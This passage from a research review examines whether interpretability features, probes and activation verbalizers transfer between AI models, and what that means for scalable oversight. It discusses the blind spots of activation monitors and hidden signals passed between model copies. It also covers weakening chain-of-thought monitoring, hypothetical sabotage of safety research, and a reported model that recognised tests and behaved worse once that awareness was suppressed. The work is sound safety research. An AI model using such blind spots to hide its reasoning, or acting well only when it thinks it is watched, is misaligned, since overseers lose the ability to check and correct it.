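Two models can share starting weights in two ways. They can start fine-tuning from the same trained model, as a student and its teacher usually do, or they can start pretraining from the same random weights and then see different data. Tang and colleagues tested these cases separately, using small Pythia and OLMo models. The table shows the share of students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase in probability among those students, in percentage points.

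| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained model | 97%, +35.3 | 86%, +9.6 |
| Only the initial random weights | 47%, +6.0 | 37%, +2.1 |
| Only the pretraining data (for Pythia, its order) | 16%, +1.9 | 48%, +3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, +0.8 | 37%, +2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, even without shared weights, but sharing the whole trained model made the effect much larger. In Pythia, changing the order of the training data while keeping the same initial weights reduced the median effect from 35.3 points to 6.0. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing nothing. The accidental links between animals and numbers must therefore develop largely during pretraining rather than come from the random initial weights.

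More complex traits may be even more specific to one model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters. A student from the same model, Qwen3.6, learned from the teacher's answers to other prompts and reached 59.8% accuracy in one set-up, about 32 points above the original model. A student from a different model, Nemotron 3, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

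Preferences transfer between models more easily when the training signal contains something readable. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the tokens it chose. This transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The students' training text contained no bears, but the teacher's probabilities for words such as "bear" were still slightly raised. When the researchers used only the teacher's top ten tokens and removed animal names from the signal, some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

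Phantom transfer is a similar effect in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing number sequences. Preferences passed between model families even after filters had removed every reference to them. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify by reading it.

In both cases, the part of the signal that transferred between models seems to have been mostly the part that people could have recognized. This is some of the better evidence that interpretable signals transfer more widely, because the readable and unreadable parts came from the same teachers and carried the same preference.

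### Inputs that only one model recognizes

The experiments on images that look mislabelled show that networks respond to differences that people don't notice. Networks also ignore differences that are obvious to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied these ignored differences using model metamers, which are inputs that a model represents in almost the same way as a natural image or sound.

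The researchers made the images by adjusting random noise until its activations at some layer matched those of a photograph. Athanasiadis and colleagues did the same in their stricter version of model stitching. From that layer on, the model processes the image as it would the photograph and assigns it the same class.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognized metamers from early layers because these looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at deeper layers and was close to chance for the last layers of ten standard image models. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Models trained without labels gave similar results, as did models trained to recognize speech, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

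Other networks mostly failed to recognize the metamers that people couldn't, even though the networks learn from similar data by similar methods. Feather and colleagues showed each model's metamers to all the others, and the others generally failed to recognize those from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of image models and 144 layers of speech models, the metamers that people recognized were also the ones that other models recognized.

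Part of this correlation comes from depth. Metamers from early layers are nearly copies of the original, so both people and other models recognize them, while those from late layers are hard for both. But depth isn't the whole explanation, because adversarial training made late-layer metamers more recognizable to both people and other models. Feather and colleagues conclude that each model is insensitive to its own particular set of differences between inputs, and that adversarial training removes some of these model-specific insensitivities.

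This seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose imperceptible patterns transferred between networks. A likely explanation is that the patterns in ordinary photographs help to predict the label, so training leads every network to learn them. Training favors no particular response to noise-like images, so a network's response to them depends on the weights it happened to learn. Metamers also test everything a layer represents at once, so a metamer could preserve many features that other models share and still be unrecognizable to them because it lacks a few others.

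How well people recognize a model's metamers predicts whether other models will recognize them, but not how well the model handles distribution shift. Across 26 image models, human recognition of final-layer metamers did not correlate significantly with accuracy on distorted or otherwise unusual images (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

### How far each signal travels

These signals can be roughly ordered by how different two models can be before the second stops responding to the signal.

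| Range | Signals | What people can recognize in them |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly one trained model and its copies | Preferences carried by numbers; most late-layer metamers | Almost nothing |
| Mainly models trained in the same way | Non-robust image features | Little, although some are fragments of visible patterns |
| Many models | Unreadable strings; faint cues in filtered text; features of slightly robust networks | Keywords, hints or partly recognizable shapes |

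Unstable SAE features transfer even less in one sense, because they often fail to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE on the same model.

The signals that transfer more widely tend to contain more that people can recognize, but a signal's origin may matter more than its recognizability. A link between cats and certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so other models are unlikely to share it. A faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs is in the photographs themselves, and any network that learns to classify them can use it. Most features that people can describe also come from the data, so they would transfer more widely on average even if being describable made no difference.

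The ordering is approximate because the experiments selected their signals differently. Duan and colleagues searched for strings that worked on two models at once, which favours strings that also work on others. The studies of subliminal learning used whatever numbers a single teacher produced. Searching for number sequences that affect several models at once would make the comparison fairer, and might reveal opaque signals that transfer more widely.

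## What the evidence means for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. If a model writes a program too long for anyone to review, a person's approval is weak evidence that the program is safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) contrasts tasks that have an objective benchmark with hard-to-supervise ones, where flawed human judgment can let a model's errors go undetected.

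In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Interpretability could help with all three by letting overseers examine how a model arrived at its output as well as the output itself.

But interpreting a model takes a lot of work, and developers soon replace it with a more capable one. The hope is that overseers could reuse what they learned. Suppose a team spends a year establishing that a certain feature is active when a model conceals something from its user. If the next model has the same feature, the team starts with a working detector. The argument for this hope has four premises:

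1. Interpretable features recur in more capable models.
2. Overseers can find them there, either by matching features or by fitting a map between the models.
3. The features keep their meaning in the new model and on new data.
4. Whatever overseers leave uninterpreted has little effect on the behavior they care about.

None of these premises requires interpretable features to transfer better than opaque ones. Interpretable features could transfer better in every comparison and still be too unreliable for overseers to depend on across models and tasks. Opaque features matter because of the last premise. If they affect behavior and recur across models as often as interpretable ones, overseers will have the same blind spots with each new model.

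Small losses also add up. If the first three tests are independent and 90% of a team's 100 useful features pass each one, about 73 will still work in the new model. The last premise is about features outside those 100.

### Whether the relevant features recur

On average, features that people can describe recur more often than those they can't, at least in the image models and SAEs where researchers have compared the two. But an overseer relies on particular features, and these may not recur even when they are easy to describe. For example, the feature that made Qwen follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions was easy to describe and had an obvious effect on behavior, yet it seemed to have no direct counterpart in Llama.

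The capacity model of Dravid and colleagues gives another reason for caution. In that model, features get clean neurons in order of their importance to the network's training objective. A feature for concealing information from a user might matter a lot to an overseer but do little to predict ordinary text, so it could rank low. A larger network can give clean neurons to more features, which helps, but the older, smaller network might not have had a clean version of that feature for anyone to study.

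A related problem is that larger models have a smaller proportion of neurons in common with other models. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, of which 2,000 are shared with other models. If the number of shared neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.6, a model with 10 million neurons will have about 32,000 shared ones, and the proportion will fall from 2% to 0.3%. Even if every neuron in the smaller model had a counterpart in the larger one, descriptions of those 100,000 neurons would cover only 1% of the 10 million.

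How worrying this is depends on what the non-universal neurons do. Nandan and colleagues found that switching them all off in small GPT-2 models barely changed the predictions. If that were also true of the largest models, overseers could ignore most of these neurons. But it would be risky to assume that a more capable model's new abilities come only from neurons it shares with weaker models.

Overseers could also describe the new model's features from scratch. This takes fairly little work, because language models can write and score the descriptions, as Paulo and colleagues showed. Experiments that establish what a feature does take much more, so reuse would save the most work there.

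### Carrying tools to behavior nobody has seen

The experiments with linear maps show a practical gain, though it is smallest where the maps work best. Armstrong and colleagues transferred the refusal direction between models very successfully using only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. But an overseer with those 32 prompts could run them through the new model and compute that model's refusal direction without using the old one.

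The correctness direction is closer to what scalable oversight needs, because people often can't supply the right answers to hard questions. Overseers could find the direction in a weaker model, using questions whose answers they can check, and transfer it to a stronger one. This worked on Armstrong and colleagues' science questions, but the researchers knew the answers to all of them. On questions too hard for the weaker model, the transferred direction might track what is true, or only what looks plausible to a model of the weaker one's ability.

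A tool carried from one model to another also needs a map fitted to text that varies along the tool's direction, and nobody has such text for behavior that no model has yet shown. For example, overseers might worry that a future model will subtly sabotage safety research when it believes nobody is checking. They could write stories about sabotage or train a small model to commit it, but the resulting activations might be quite different from those during real sabotage by the future model.

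Similar prompts from other datasets worked fairly well as stand-ins for refusal. But those prompts were still harmful and harmless requests, so the researchers knew what kind of text to look for.

Overseers would also struggle to tell whether the transfer had worked, because measuring recovery requires examples of the behavior in the target model. Without them, if a transferred sabotage detector never goes off, overseers can't tell whether the model is behaving well or the map has lost the feature. The coverage score can show that the map's training text was unsuitable, but it can't confirm that the new model has the feature.

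A map between two models can't supply concepts that the older model lacks. If the new model finds a computer security exploit that the older one couldn't have understood, the older one probably has no direction that represents it.

### Why a plausible label is not enough

Even if a feature transfers intact to the new model, its old description may not fit there. The SAE feature for "living room" was nearly perfect in English but inactive in French, and moving to a more capable model changes both the network and the kinds of text it processes.

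The description may also have been too vague to begin with. Suppose a language model labels a feature "deception" because it is active in passages about lying. The feature might represent lying as a topic, or it might help the model being studied decide to mislead its user. Both kinds of feature would be active in many of the same passages, so a good detection score couldn't distinguish them. A monitor built on the topic feature would raise an alarm whenever someone asked for a summary of *Othello*, and might miss a model that was misleading its user about a spreadsheet.

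*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that a single label tends to combine, including that the activations contain some information and that the model uses it. It gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

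Intervening on a feature can show that the model uses it. But Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behavior, from its causal role, meaning what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the disruption is larger than the silenced region's own contribution to singing.

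Researchers may also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a feature's importance because removing it has little effect. When they remove an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input.

Applied to the "deception" feature, a stricter test would go roughly like this:

1. State what the feature supposedly does, such as making the model withhold a fact that it has recalled.
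2. Work out what should change without the feature and what shouldn't. The model should now mention the fact, but its summary of *Othello* should be about the same.
3. Remove the feature and check both predictions.
4. Repeat with other directions of the same size, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect.
5. Carry the feature to the new model and run the test again.

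The last step matters because a direction that has a specific effect in one model can lose that specificity when mapped to another, as Syed's misalignment directions did.

Researchers can't run this test on millions of features, so they need a shortlist. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behavior. If this result holds up, overseers could use these connections to decide which features to test first.

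Hu and colleagues also suggest that a mechanism may be more stable than its parts. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. Overseers might therefore do better to reuse a hypothesis about the mechanism than a feature direction. For example, if one model withholds a fact by recalling it and then suppressing it, they could look for the same two steps in the next model, even if it has none of the original features.

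### What the descriptions leave out

Incomplete coverage matters more for concluding that a model isn't concealing something than for concluding that it is. An overseer needs only one reliable feature for concealment to detect it, but has to rule out every other way the model might represent the same plan before concluding that it's absent.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing something, and a monitor that relies on known features never raises a false alarm. If those features would catch 70% of cases, seeing no alarm reduces the chance to about 3%. If they would catch only 30%, seeing no alarm reduces it to about 7%. Overseers generally don't know which detection rate applies, because they can't count the cases they have no features for.

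An SAE's reconstruction quality isn't enough to show how reliably it can be used to detect dangerous plans, because a feature can be crucial to behavior and account for very little variance. Using an SAE that explains 65% of the variance in the activations won't necessarily detect 65% of dangerous plans.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that linear regression on the original activations could predict about half of what SAEs leave unexplained. The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, and some of it may be error that the SAE itself introduces. The passages that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs reconstructed poorly, so overseers can't assume that a larger SAE will reduce the error evenly across passages.

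Another way to judge what SAEs leave out is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on LessWrong estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

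The rise in loss can look small in comparison. If the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has 10^0.15 ≈ 1.4 times as much removable loss. Inserting an SAE that raises this part from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore gives the model the same loss as one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

This estimate is rough, and SAEs have improved since 2024. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the claim seemed true but that the right curve for the conversion is hard to find. If the estimate is even approximately right, it is a particular problem for overseers, because the SAE's features would account for the behavior of a much weaker model and could leave out the abilities that make the real one hard to supervise.

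Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that so much of a network is hard to describe, arguing in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that many neurons in the image network InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in its design and weak tools for studying it. In a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

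If Cammarata is right, overseers could work with neurons directly, and some of the dark matter would come from SAEs rather than from the networks. Neurons are part of the model's own computation, so describing them involves no reconstruction error. However, Cammarata presents the idea informally, as a working hypothesis, and it fits poorly with Dravid and colleagues' finding that unshared neurons in image models became less selective as the models grew. Even if people could interpret every neuron in two models, the models might share few neurons, so descriptions written for the old model might not be reusable for the new one.

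### Feature monitors, probes and activation verbalizers

Overseers who want to monitor a model's activations have three main options.

| Method | What it requires | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable features or neurons | A description of what to look for | Needs no labelled examples | Usually less accurate than a trained classifier |
| Ordinary probes | Labelled examples of the behavior | Usually the most accurate on known behavior | Can learn a shortcut without anyone noticing |
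| Activation verbalizers | Enough computing power to train two models | Can reveal things nobody thought to ask about | Sometimes makes false claims |

Probes are the obvious choice if overseers have plenty of examples and care mainly about accuracy. Nobody has to understand the direction a probe uses, and probes usually did better than SAE probes on shifted data.

Interpretable neurons are useful when there are no examples to train on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

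An overseer can choose a neuron from its description without an example of the behavior, which partly addresses the problem of behavior nobody has seen. But somebody still has to think of the behavior, and the model has to have a neuron that matches it.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so descriptions of neurons may transfer better between versions of one model than between model generations. However, most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, so a model can stop showing signs of something it still represents.

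An activation verbalizer takes a different approach by translating the whole activation into text. An earlier method, *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using a dataset that paired activations with questions and answers. To build such a dataset, researchers have to know something about what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two copies of the model under study:

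1. Take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer of the original model.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a token. The verbalizer writes an explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to work out the original activation. Call its answer ĥ.
4. Train both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible on average. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

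As Anthropic explains in its summary of the method, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Training both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

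The explanations have already been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal check. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the explanation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. The explanation therefore captured something the model used, but not precisely enough to control the rhyme reliably.

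For oversight, the most relevant use is detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, because a model might behave well only while it believes it is being evaluated. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, so the researchers instead confirmed that the explanations mentioned it more often in tests than in real use, and less often in more realistic tests.

The main weakness is that verbalizers make things up. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The training procedure helps explain this, because an invented king from the right dynasty may let the reconstructor recover most of the activation, so the verbalizer can still receive a high reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in explanations for several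 neighbouring tokens.

The reconstruction loss also doesn't require the explanations to be readable. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for changing too much keep them in ordinary English, but the two copies could still come to exchange information through word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. Subliminal learning shows that text can carry such signals between copies of one model.

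Using a new verbalizer for each model would largely remove the need for individual features to recur across models, because each verbalizer would work from the new model's own concepts, including any that the old model lacked. But it would still have to express those concepts in words. If a feature tracks something people have no concept for, the verbalizer might describe the nearest familiar concept instead, and an overseer might not notice that anything was missing.

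### What the laboratories are prioritizing

Reading activations has become more urgent because an easier form of oversight, reading a model's chain of thought, is getting weaker. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that checking this text for signs of intended misbehavior was promising but possibly fragile. By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening.

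OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before any further training, and models with certain architectural changes, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning text contains. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but they expect chains of thought to become less informative as models become more capable.

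Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly for this reason. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misaligned thinking that the model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning.

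Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, using measurable tasks to check their progress. They cite the disappointing performance of SAE probes on shifted data as one example of what can be learned from such tasks. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

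The post's main example shows what overseers can do without that level of understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They could describe the vector and check its effect in the model they were testing, so they didn't need it to transfer from another model, and they didn't need to understand the rest of the network.

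Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complex ones only when those fail. Under this rule, the case for a monitor built on interpretable features is strongest when overseers have no labelled examples to train a probe on, or when they suspect a probe has learned a shortcut.
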